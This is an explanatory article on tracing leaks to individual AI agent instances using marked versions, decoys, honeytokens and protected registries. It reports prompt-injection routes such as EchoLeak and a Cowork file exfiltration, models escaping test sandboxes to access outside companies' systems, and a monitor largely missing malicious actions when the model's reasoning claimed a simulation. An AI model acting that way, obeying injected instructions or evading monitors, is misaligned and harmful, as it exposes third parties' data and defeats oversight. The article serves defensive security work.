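# Tracing a Leak to One AI Agent Among Many: Marked Information, Decoys and Their Limits

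## What leak tracing is and where it comes from

Leak tracing means finding out which of several parties with access to a piece of information passed it to someone not entitled to have it. Intelligence services developed its methods to catch people, and organisations that run large numbers of AI agents now need them to identify which agent leaked.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents working on its sales contracts, and on Monday all of them read the same confidential pricing file. On Thursday a passage from the file appears on a public forum. Every agent had a legitimate reason to open the file and saw identical text, so neither the access nor the passage shows which one leaked it. The leak could also have come from a tool the agents use or an outside service that handles their traffic.

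An AI *agent* is a language model set up to carry out a task in steps. It reads material, takes an action, reads the result and continues. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own context, tools and credentials, and thousands of instances can share the same model. The *context* is the text available to an instance at a given moment, including its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions. A *tool* is anything outside the model that the instance can use, such as a web search or an email account. A *subagent* is an instance that another instance starts to do part of a job, often passing along part of its own context. Subagents complicate tracing because a confidential file can reach instances that no human gave it to.

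In a *prompt injection*, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A supplier's web page, for example, might contain an invisible instruction to paste any open files into a search query. A *compromised instance* is one that sends out information or follows instructions when it should not, whether because of an attack, a bad tool or aims of its own. Security specialists call this unauthorized sending of information *exfiltration*.

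The company with the leaked pricing file must answer three questions, and evidence that answers one may not help at all with the others.

- Has anything leaked? Here it is enough to compare the passage with the file and to check that the same words were not already public.
- Who leaked it? This is the problem of *attribution*, and it needs something that differs from suspect to suspect. If all the instances read identical text, the passage was equally likely to appear whichever of them sent it, and an instance that stood at one chance in 1,000 before the discovery still stands at one in 1,000 after it.
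- Why did it leak? The answer lies in the history of the particular instance: what it had read, what instructions it had, which tools it called. Nobody can look there before knowing which instance to look at.

### Marked versions and decoys

A *canary trap* makes attribution possible by giving each suspect a different version of the file. The versions are alike in substance, but each has a feature, called a *mark*, that no other version has. For example, instance 417 reads that a discount "applies from early March", and instance 418 reads that it "takes effect at the start of March". A protected record, the *registry*, lists which mark went to which suspect and when. If the forum passage has the wording of version 417, the investigator can use the registry to trace it to instance 417.

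That inference holds only if nobody else had version 417. In 2008 Elon Musk reportedly sent Tesla's employees slightly different versions of an e-mail, hoping to catch whoever was leaking. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own copy, which gave the staff a version they could leak without being identified. An AI instance that saves its marked file to a shared folder, or copies it to a subagent, weakens the inference in the same way without anyone noticing.

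The trap also works on a single suspect. In a post quoted in the English judgment *Vardy v Rooney* (Warby, 2020), Coleen Rooney, the wife of a well-known footballer, explained how she had found the source of newspaper stories about her private life. Over five months she put false stories on her private Instagram account and let only one follower's account see them. The *Sun* printed the ones about gender selection in Mexico, a return to television and a flooded basement. Rooney publicly named the account as Rebekah Vardy's, and Vardy sued for libel.

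Vardy lost, but the court based its conclusion on each post on several kinds of evidence taken together, not on the planted stories alone. According to *Rebekah Vardy v Coleen Rooney*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, Vardy's publicist also had access to the account, and the court found that Vardy had leaked the posts through the publicist. Rooney's trap had identified the account, but it took a trial to establish who was responsible. The same problem arises with AI agents whenever two instances share a credential, because a trap that identifies the credential does not show which instance used it.

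A *decoy* is a file, credential, tool or service that nobody doing honest work has a reason to touch, so the contact itself is the evidence and nobody has to wait for a leaked passage to surface. A decoy that is a piece of data, such as a fake access key, is called a *honeytoken*. In the standard example, which appears in a paper published by Symantec (2003), a hospital adds a medical record for a fictitious patient called John F. Kennedy to its database. Hundreds of employees may have legitimate access to thousands of records, and it is hard to work out who should see which, but none of them has a valid reason to open the fake one.

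The two methods catch different conduct. Marked information reveals a leak only when the text turns up elsewhere, because each instance is supposed to read its marked file. A decoy can raise an alarm as soon as someone reads or uses it, which may be before any information has leaked. But a decoy won't catch an instance that leaks only the pricing file it was told to read, because that instance never touches the decoy. An alarm also doesn't always identify the instance responsible. If one fake key lies in a folder open to all 1,000 instances and somebody tries it from an outside address, the company learns that the key leaked, but any of the 1,000 instances could have leaked it.

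Combining the methods helps with that. The Symantec paper suggests planting a bogus e-mail in each senior manager's inbox, each with a different login and password for a fake finance server. An attempt to log in then reveals whose mail the intruder has been reading, though identifying the intruder still requires tracing the connection.

### From the barium meal to the honeyword

MI5, the British domestic security service, called its version the barium meal test, after the medical procedure in which a patient swallows a substance that shows up on an X-ray. An officer might invent a dead drop (a hiding place for passing messages), tell only one suspected double agent about it, and then check the site for signs of disturbance. The name became public through *Spycatcher*, the 1987 memoir of the former MI5 officer Peter Wright. The book discussed the service's practices and techniques at length,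 according to The National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair*.

In the same year, the novelist Tom Clancy coined the term "canary trap" in *Patriot Games*. His hero, Jack Ryan, issues a secret report in 96 numbered copies, each with its own combination of differently worded summary paragraphs. Ryan makes those paragraphs lurid so that a reporter will want to quote them word for word, since a paraphrase by either the leaker or the reporter would remove the mark.

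"Canary" has since picked up other, easily confused meanings in computing. Making Science Public's *Canaries all the way down* (2026) distinguishes several of them. The miner's canary was a passive warning of gas. A stack canary is a value in a computer's memory. If it is overwritten, the program crashes on purpose before an attacker can exploit the error. Machine-learning researchers have used "canary" for random word sequences that test whether a model memorises its training data. A canary token is bait, and the term means the same as "honeytoken".

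Computer decoys were in use before the terms for them. In August 1986 an intruder broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll and his colleagues let him continue while they traced him. His connections were too short for telephone technicians to narrow the source beyond a particular German city. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) recounts how the team kept him connected longer by inventing memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. They closed the files to everyone except the owner and the system manager, and set alarms on them. The intruder found the memos and read them for more than an hour, which gave the technicians enough time to complete the trace.

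The files also offered further documents by mail from a secretary who did not exist. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her. Her name worked as a mark because it appeared only in the files, so the writer must have got the information, directly or through others, from the person who read them in Germany. Stoll's team learned from the letter that the intruder was passing material on, which the telephone trace could not have shown.

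The word "honeytoken" dates from 21 February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros used it on a security mailing list for information that should never move across a network, so that spotting it there means something is wrong. Lance Spitzner, who worked on honeypots (whole computers set up as decoys), forwarded the message to a second list in Spitzner (2003), *HoneyTokens*. In the same thread, he argued for decoys in general because they produce less noise. An organisation whose ordinary detection systems produce 5,000 alerts a day might get five or ten from a honeypot, and most of those will deserve action. Spitzner's fuller treatment, the paper with the Kennedy record, followed in July and gave the standard definition of a honeytoken as a digital resource "whose value lies in the unauthorized use of that resource".

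Ten years later Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied decoys to passwords. Computer systems normally store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash. A thief who steals the file of hashes can often recover the passwords by trying guesses until one matches, and can then log in without attracting attention. Juels and Rivest proposed storing a list of 20 hashed words for each user, made up of the real password and 19 fakes, called honeywords. A separate, hardened server stores only the position of each user's real password. When someone enters a word from the list to log in, the main system sends the word's position to that server, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong.

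A thief who recovers all 20 words and cannot tell them apart has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. More generally, let ε be the best success rate any attacker can achieve when guessing which word is real. With *k* words per user, ε is at least 1/*k*, the success rate of blind guessing. An attacker who tries a word is caught with probability at least 1 − ε. Unconvincing fakes raise ε, but the scheme can still work with them. Juels and Rivest point out that even a 25% chance of catching each attempt could be enough to expose systematic use of a stolen file. If the attempts are independent, a thief who tries ten accounts at that risk sets off at least one alarm about 94% of the time.

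The separate server is an early form of the registry. Anyone who can read the list of fakes can avoid them, so the list cannot be stored on the machine that the thief is expected to steal from. For the same reason, an organisation tracing its own agents has to keep the registry where none of those agents can read it.

### What changes when the suspect is an AI agent

Investigators can usually still question a human suspect and examine their bank account a week after a leak, but an AI instance may exist for only four minutes. By the time the pricing passage reaches the forum, the instance that sent it has probably finished its task and shut down, leaving only what the company chose to record. If nobody recorded which version went to which instance when it was issued, investigators cannot find out later.

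Good records of an AI agent, though, can be far more complete than anything an investigator has on a person. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded by reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

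Instances of one model are also copies of each other. Investigators of a human leak can look for someone with a grudge, debts or a distinctive way of writing, but 1,000 instances of the same model don't differ in these ways. They differ in what they have read, what they can access and what someone asked them to do. If the fault lies in the model itself, shutting down the instance that leaked achieves very little, because the other 999 have the same fault and may act on it when they get the same opportunity.

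Investigators can rerun an AI instance on the same input, or with one document removed, which gives them a major advantage over those investigating people. The results need careful interpretation because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and web pages and databases change between runs. If an instance leaks in one run out of ten, there is about a 12% chance that twenty reruns will show no leak.

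Motive also matters less with AI agents. A human source generally has a lasting reason to leak and will do it again if the first attempt goes well, which is why Rooney could wait five months. An instance under prompt injection may have behaved well until it opened one web page. The next instance, started a minute later on another task, retains nothing from the episode and will behave well unless it opens the same page. Investigators may therefore need to find the document that caused the leak, and identifying the instance may be useful only because it leads them to that document.

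### Detection, attribution and prevention

Detection means learning that something has leaked or that someone is trying to leak it. Attribution means naming the source, which risks a *false accusation*, or naming an innocent suspect. Prevention means stopping the information from getting out. Marks and decoys are used mainly for detection and attribution. Honeywords on their own are used only for detection, since the alarm shows that someone has stolen the password file but not who.

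A Canadian case shows that marking copies can reveal whose copy leaked without preventing the leak. Alberta's election office gives registered parties the provincial list of electors, which covers 2.9 million people, and marks each copy to identify its recipient. According to Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026), the office received credible information on 27 April 2026 that a group called the Centurion Project might have a party's copy. By 30 April it had publicly identified the copy as the Republican Party of Alberta's and obtained a court injunction against further use.

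The marks traced the leak quickly and precisely, at least as far as the party. The court still had to order the party and the group to name everyone to whom they had given the list or access to it, because a mark on the party's copy does not show where the data went next. The data was already out, and Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) conceded that under current law the office cannot prevent a legitimate recipient from distributing the list. The office could, however, use the marks again by checking incoming petitions for the "seeded names" in the party's copy.

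Preventing a leak requires an additional mechanism that acts on the alarm. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) pairs honeytokens with inference hooks, which are checks attached to the model as it runs, to stop agents that exceed their scope as well as detect them. However, stopping an agent at once makes the leak harder to trace, because its source is no longer active. Juels and Rivest let the system's owner choose whether to refuse the login or allow it and raise a silent alarm. Stoll chose to watch his intruder for most of a year and limited the harm by hand. When the intruder seemed to be downloading something sensitive, the team put noise on the line so that he would blame the network.

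## Listing the suspects: how agents come to leak

Before planting a mark or a decoy, an organisation has to work out who or what could have passed the information on. A suspect that never received its own version can't be identified, and its leaks will look like somebody else's. Suppose an email tool secretly copies every message it sends. If instance 417 uses it to send a colleague a paragraph of the pricing file, the copy that reaches the thief will have 417's wording, and suspicion will fall on 417 even though it did its job properly.

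One way to list the suspects is to follow a confidential file through the system and write down everything that holds a copy at some point: the instance, its subagents, the tools, and the company hosting the model. This method misses hostile documents, which carry instructions that cause leaks, and stolen credentials, which let a thief fetch the file without involving any instance.

### The instance and its subagents

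An instance can leak without being attacked. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the machine's environment variables (settings that programs share, often including passwords) and exposed live passwords.

Other leaks look like ordinary publishing. Coding agents left more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 firms in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features, according to Corvin's *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reported that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 cases out of 100 in simulated publishing tasks run by Cyberhaven. Cyberhaven sells data protection and designed the tasks,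 so the 87% figure isn't an estimate of how often agents leak in real work. But the result suggests that an investigator shouldn't assume an attack caused the leak.

Each instance of an agent should have its own mark, preferably a new one for each task. Marking by department would take less work, but it might leave 50 copies of the same agent as suspects. Secrets should be unique in the same way. If every instance has a different database password, a leaked password shows which instance received it.

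Subagents are harder to mark because another instance usually writes the text they receive. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private information that text carries. Each of their 1,000 scenarios gave the agents a set of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needed about three. For example, an agent booking an appointment needs the patient's name and preferences, but not the diagnosis. Across 4,979 runs on five models, all now old, they checked the final output, the messages between agents and the shared memory.

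When several agents worked together, the final output revealed something it shouldn't have in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for an agent working alone. But the messages between agents revealed such information in 68.8% of runs, and the shared memory in 46.7%. In one healthcare workflow, the appointment confirmation disclosed nothing it shouldn't have, but the internal message used to produce it contained the patient's complete medical record.

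El Yagoubi and colleagues found a leak somewhere in 68.9% of runs and in the final output in 27.2%. Checking only final outputs would therefore miss leaks in 41.7% of all runs, or about 61% of the runs that had a leak. They describe the 41.7% as the share of violations missed, but it is a share of all runs.

A "leak" in an internal message means only that one agent told another more than the recipient needed to know, and the information may not have left the company. But every such message adds a suspect. If instance 417 copies its file to six subagents, all seven instances hold a file with 417's mark. To tell them apart, the software that starts each subagent has to replace the file with a newly marked version and record that version in the registry, since the parent will just pass on the text it has.

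### Tools

Many agents use tools through MCP servers, programs that connect models to email, databases and other software using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. One of them, postmark-mcp, sent emails as advertised for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's server. The security company Koi found the line and estimated, from 1,500 downloads a week, that about 300 organisations were using the package. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and reports a little over 1,643 total downloads before the package was removed, so Koi's estimate may be high.

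The agents had no sign of this, because the tool still returned a success message when they used it to send an email. Marked text in the stolen emails would have pointed to the instances that wrote them, all of which were innocent.

So a tool needs its own mark, in text that no instance handles. The firm can have an ordinary script send a uniquely worded message through the tool to an inbox the firm controls. If the wording turns up anywhere else, the tool or the mail services beyond it leaked the message. This test can miss a leak, though. The stolen emails went to a private server, where a marked sentence might never have been found. A fake password in the message is more likely to raise an alarm, because a thief may try to use it.

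A tool that passes the test once may fail it later. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts local tools, whose code a firm can read and keep at a fixed version, with remote tools, which can change at any time after approval. A firm therefore has to send the test message regularly if it uses a remote tool.

### Documents, messages and people that give instructions

EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It let an outsider take a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the route from public material, without having reproduced the attack:

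1. The email contained instructions written to look like normal business text.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents and followed the instructions.
3. Copilot put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. It refused unknown sites but trusted a Microsoft Teams service, and that service fetched the address and so delivered the data to the attacker's server.

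Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 to Microsoft, which fixed it in May and announced it on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft knew of no case of anyone using it against a customer.

An investigator of such a leak would have had little evidence. The employee saw what looked like a broken image, the data left through one of Microsoft's own services, and the email had told Copilot not to mention it. Marks in the internal documents could have shown whose Copilot session leaked, but not which email was responsible. The company can't put a mark in a message before an attacker sends it, but it can number every incoming item and record which sessions retrieve it. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing traffic for investigations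 like this.

A hostile file caused a similar leak in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, according to a report Anthropic received from outside the company. Cowork runs code in an isolated virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. The file contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read the other files in the same folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The network check allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

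A list of the addresses contacted would have shown nothing wrong, because only the key distinguished this upload from a legitimate one. Anthropic fixed the problem by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. A firm tracing a leak likewise needs to record both where each request went and which credential it used.

Instructions can also arrive through a person. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher used an email to trick an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of the steps was to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 retries of the prompt. That rate measures how reliably this one prompt worked on Claude, not how many employees would have fallen for the email. An investigator who traced the leak to the instance would find that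 it had done what its user typed, and would then have to ask where the user got the text.

Anthropic's staff later discussed the prompt on Slack, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. A firm can mark a hostile document once it has found it, and staff did this by adding a canary string to the thread, so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Stolen credentials and model hosts

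Sometimes no instance is involved in the leak. From 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August, attackers used access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to take data from companies' Salesforce databases. Such tokens let one program use another without a password. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected. The tokens gave the attackers direct access to the databases, so they did not need to manipulate the chat agent.

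Drift's owner, Salesloft, announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect the application. It did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, and Google did not warn the public until 26 August. During those six days, a customer with a leak could easily have been investigating its own staff and agents.

Each instance should therefore have a separate credential for each service it uses. When someone misuses a credential, the firm knows which instance it belonged to, though not how the thief got it.

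The company hosting the model belongs on the list too, because it receives every prompt in full. Each host needs its own marked prompts. The security company Dragos used this method to show that outsiders were accessing secrets sent to AI services (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*).

### Why not simply read the logs?

If a firm keeps a full transcript of every instance, it may not need marks. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found the three intrusions described earlier, which came from six runs. In the most serious case, four runs attacked the same company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed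 anything. Marks would probably have added little, because the transcripts already showed which model was responsible, what it did at each step and what reasons it gave.

Anthropic began the review that caught the activity only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that until then it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, credits Anthropic with catching the activity by auditing itself, but adds that the timeline, with a first intrusion in April, left room for improvement.

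The first search also missed an incident. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

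A random 1% sample of all runs has only about a 7% chance of including any of these seven.

There are too many transcripts to read by hand, and automated checks make mistakes. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a search for exact planted strings found only 8% of leaks, because agents mostly paraphrased. Combining it with pattern matching and a language model that judged meaning raised the detection rate to 93%, but 4.8% of passages without leaks were also flagged. At that rate, 100,000 passages without leaks would produce 4,800 false alarms.

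A model that reads transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning in them. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code registry while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with Mythos 5's reasoning included and about 50% with it removed.

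### When a mark adds something

Marks should differ between exactly those suspects that the logs cannot tell apart. If only one suspect remains after the investigator has read every available log, a mark can only confirm the result. If several remain, a mark helps only if they received different versions of the passage. For example, if 50 instances opened the pricing file according to the logs, 50 versions can narrow the search to one instance and whatever handled its copy. Two versions, one for each department, would leave about 25 instances.

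**Audit logs can be incomplete.** In July 2025 a researcher at the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause this. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (TonyRedmond, 2025) confirms that Microsoft fixed the fault in August. Microsoft told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers, so firms that relied on the log had no way of knowing it was incomplete.

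Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, had a different gap. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found four kinds of administrative change that were not logged in September 2025. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off conversation recording and extracted the agent's data, all without leaving a log entry. Microsoft fixed the logging in October, but in March 2026 two of the four kinds of change were again sometimes missing from the logs.

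A marked file could still have exposed a leak in either product if the registry didn't depend on the faulty log. The system that hands out the file should therefore itself record which version it hands out.

According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026), AI agents under evaluation read confidential files at several Indian businesses. The businesses did not detect this and learned of it because the model providers, who held the logs, came forward.

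Marks don't always fill this gap. On 30 October 2026, WorkOS, which makes software for developers, noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal sales tool. It couldn't trace them further from its own records. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) recounts that WorkOS learned the rest when a security researcher came forward to say that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment. Marking the records in the sales tool would have identified only the tool, which WorkOS already knew.

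**The logs don't show the channel.** With postmark-mcp, each email looked like a normal success. Anthropic makes the same point about tools that return hostile instructions, where the log shows only a "successful, authorized API call". Marks can help because they travel with the text, whatever route it takes, but only if the text surfaces somewhere the firm can see it.

### A suspect table for a small firm

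Suppose a firm runs 200 instances with 12 tools and three model hosts. Each instance uses one host and three tools. It has a separate credential for each tool, so there are 600 credentials in total. If the work is evenly spread, each tool serves 50 instances and each host about 67.

| Suspect | Number | What a leak looks like | What should carry its own mark | What the firm's logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
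| Instance | 200 | Its version appears in a public repository, an email or a web request | The file, for each instance and task | Every step, if the firm keeps full transcripts |
| Subagent | Varies | The parent's version appears, though the parent sent nothing out | The text it receives from the parent | Messages between agents, if the firm keeps them |
| Tool | 12 | Versions from several instances that share the tool | A test message that goes through that tool alone | A successful call |
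| Incoming document or message | No limit | Instances leak after reading the same item | Nothing in advance; the firm numbers each item on arrival | Which instances retrieved the item, if the firm records it |
| Credential | 600 | Requests from a strange address, or while the instance is idle | The credential itself | A valid login |
| Model host | 3 | Versions from instances that share the host but not their tools | A test prompt that goes to that host alone | The prompt going out and the answer coming back |

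A mark given to an instance identifies the route its copy took. If a passage with instance 87's wording appears on a forum, the suspects are instance 87, any subagents it started, its three tools and its host. That is at least five suspects, and a stolen credential or a hostile document could also be the cause.

More leaked passages would narrow this down. Suppose five appear, each from a different instance, and all five instances use the email tool. If the tool is unrelated to the leaks, the chance that five instances picked at random from 200 would all be among its 50 users is about 1 in 1,200. But the firm has 12 tools, and a match with any of them would have looked just as suspicious, so the chance of some such coincidence is up to 1 in 100.

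That is still suspicious, but instances that share an email tool probably do similar work and read mail from the same customers. A single hostile message sent to all of them would produce the same pattern. The firm can tell the two explanations apart by sending its marked test message through the email tool with no instance involved and no incoming mail. If that message leaks, a customer's email can't be the cause.

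## Designing marks that identify one recipient

A mark can identify an instance only if it survives in the leaked text. An instance that leaks a pricing file might paste the whole file, but it is more likely to quote a paragraph, summarise the file or paraphrase it. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents mostly paraphrase. The choice of mark therefore depends on how the text will probably change as it leaks.

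### What each kind of mark survives

| Mark | Truncation | Summary | Translation | Paraphrase | How the firm learns of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique string, such as a reference number | Lost unless that part remains | Usually lost | Usually survives | Usually lost | Somebody finds the text |
| Web address or hostname | Lost unless that part remains | Usually lost | Survives | Usually lost | A server records the visit or lookup |
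| Fake credential | Lost unless that part remains | Survives if the thief wants to use it | Survives | Survives if the thief wants to use it | A service records the attempt to use it |
| Altered figure | Lost unless that part remains | Survives if the figure matters | Survives | Survives unless rounded | Somebody finds the text |
| Alternative wording | Weakens with each choice lost | Lost | Mostly lost | Lost | Somebody finds the text |
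| Choice of fact | Weakens with each fact lost | Some facts survive | Survives | Survives | Somebody finds the text |

All six survive exact copying. Web addresses, hostnames and credentials can also reveal a leak the firm would never have seen, such as one to a private server. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes how this works with Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst. A marked web address triggers an alert when somebody fetches it, a marked hostname when a program looks it up, and a marked Amazon Web Services (AWS) key when somebody tries to use it. The AWS alert can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive because it passes through Amazon's activity logs.

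Web addresses produce the most false alarms, because people click on links and indexing software fetches any address it finds. Honest agents follow links too, so instance 417 may set off an alarm by visiting an address in a file it is supposed to read. A fake credential is less likely to cause this problem, and a thief has a reason to leave it unchanged, because an altered password won't work.

The other marks work best in the part of the text that the leaker most needs to pass on. Apple reportedly caught an employee in 2023 by e-mailing staff different combinations of release dates for its software. Anyone leaking the news could reword it but had to keep the dates.

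The Alberta voter list shows the same thing with data. Global News reported that the marks were fake names, which investigators found in the Centurion Project's public database. According to Elections Alberta's *Alleged Inappropriate Distribution of List of Electors* (2026), the official list also includes telephone numbers, but the group's leader described the database as "a phone book without phone numbers". If the marks had been fake telephone numbers, they would have disappeared along with the real ones.

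### How many versions a file needs

If a document's wording can vary in several places, the number of possible combinations is the product of the number of options in each place. In Clancy's scheme, four paragraphs with six versions each give 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations, enough to make each of the 96 copies unique.

The spare combinations help when a reporter quotes only part of the report. Three paragraphs have 216 combinations, which is enough for 96 copies if Ryan assigns them carefully. He could number the versions of each paragraph from 0 to 5, add the numbers for the first three paragraphs, and use the remainder after dividing by six to choose the version of the fourth. The versions of any three paragraphs then determine the version of the remaining one, so no two copies have the same versions of three paragraphs. Two paragraphs have only 36 combinations, so an average of 2.7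 copies would share each one. Quotations from two paragraphs therefore often wouldn't identify a single copy, although Ryan says in the novel that two or three are enough.

Ten two-way choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, just enough for 1,000 instances. If a leaked passage contains only six of the ten choices, about 16 instances remain under suspicion.

A changed choice is more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose instance 417's file has "applies from" in one place, but the instance happens to write "takes effect" when it leaks the passage. The leaked passage now has a different combination of choices. Because 1,000 of the 1,024 possible combinations are assigned to instances, the firm will almost certainly accuse an innocent one.

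An eleventh choice can guard against this. The firm sets it so that the number of places using the second option is always even. Any single change makes the number odd, so the investigator can see that the mark has been altered. Twenty choices give more protection, with over a million combinations. If the firm assigns 1,000 of them at random, an altered mark has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching another instance's mark. Tracing instances that pool their versions requires even longer codes.

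Random marks can also coincide by accident. With *n* marks of *b* bits each, the expected number of matching pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2 ÷ 2ᵇ.

Two million marks make about two trillion pairs. A 32-bit mark has about 4.3 billion possible values, so about 465 pairs should match. With 64 bits, the expected number of matching pairs falls to about 0.0000001, which is also roughly the probability of any match. The longer mark takes 16 hexadecimal characters instead of eight, so there is little reason to use the shorter one.

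There usually can't be that many wording choices, so the firm should assign combinations from a list and cross off each one it uses. If 1,000 instances drew at random from the 1,024 combinations, about 488 pairs of instances would get the same combination.

### Harmless marks and a protected registry

A mark has to be harmless if it leaks. A fake credential should not give access to anything valuable, a marked hostname should belong to the firm, and an invented customer should not share a name and address with a real person. The mark also has to look ordinary, because a leaker that notices it can remove it.

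A mark must not prevent honest work. An invisible character inside a password makes the password fail, and a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a" stops a text search from finding the word. Fake records can cause trouble if someone counts them or acts on them. For example, if an agent invoices every customer in a marked list, the firm needs a way to remove the invented customers first.

The registry has to record each mark before the instance receives it. The separate server in Juels and Rivest's honeyword system is a useful model. It accepts only two commands, one to store the position of a user's real password among the decoys and one to check a position. Someone who steals only those positions can't log in as any user. At worst, the theft leaves the system as secure as it would be without honeywords.

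A firm can limit access to its registry in much the same way. The system that hands out files may add entries but not read them, and only investigators may look up a mark. Even an agent helping with the investigation may not do so, since it might be a suspect or pass entries to one. A stolen registry does more harm than a stolen list of positions, because a leaker could frame another instance by copying its mark.

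### Making fake data believable

Fake credentials and records fail if a thief can tell them from real ones. Juels and Rivest describe several ways to prevent this for honeywords, the 19 fake passwords stored beside each real one.

The simplest way to make honeywords is to keep most of the real password and replace the last few characters at random. For "BG+7y45", this might produce "BG+7q03" and "BG+7m55". But people rarely choose endings at random, so the real password can be obvious, as in Juels and Rivest's example of a list containing "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz".

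Another method builds fakes from a statistical model of real passwords or from their structure. For example, "Mice3blind" is a word followed by a digit and another word, so it might give "gold5rings". These fakes work only to the extent that the model matches how people choose passwords.

Juels and Rivest avoid the problem by changing how the real password is made. If a user proposes "RedEye2", the system adds three random digits, say 413, and the user's password becomes "RedEye2413". The fakes have the same beginning and other random digits. Because the system chooses the real and fake digits the same way, the thief can't tell which password is real. A more general version generates all 20 words first, by any method, and then picks one at random to be the real password. Even if the list looks strange, it doesn't reveal which word was picked.

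Assigning access keys to AI agents avoids a problem with human users, who may dislike having a password chosen for them. A firm can generate 20 keys in one batch, activate one at random and use the other 19 as decoys.

Fakes can also resemble the real item too closely, so that someone who knows the real one can guess them and set off false alarms. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023) measured both risks using leaked passwords. One attacker had stolen the list and knew the same user's passwords from other sites. The other had stolen nothing but knew the real password and tried to guess a honeyword. For passwords that people had chosen, no method tested kept both attackers' success rates low, because the first could easily rule out fakes unlike the user's other passwords and the second could easily guess fakes close to the real one.

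Their results for machine-generated passwords apply more directly to agents, because nearly all agent credentials are machine-generated. Fakes were convincing only if they came from the same generator as the real password. Even then, an attacker who knew several of a user's passwords could sometimes infer the generator's settings better than the site, which had only one password. A firm that issues its own keys avoids this disadvantage because it knows the generator's settings.

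Honest mistakes can also set off alarms. Juels and Rivest suggest making the three-digit endings differ by multiples of 13. Mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring digits never changes a number by a multiple of 13, so neither mistake can turn the password into a honeyword. A firm should likewise make its fake keys differ from its real ones in several characters, so that an agent that gets one character of a real key wrong doesn't set off an alarm.

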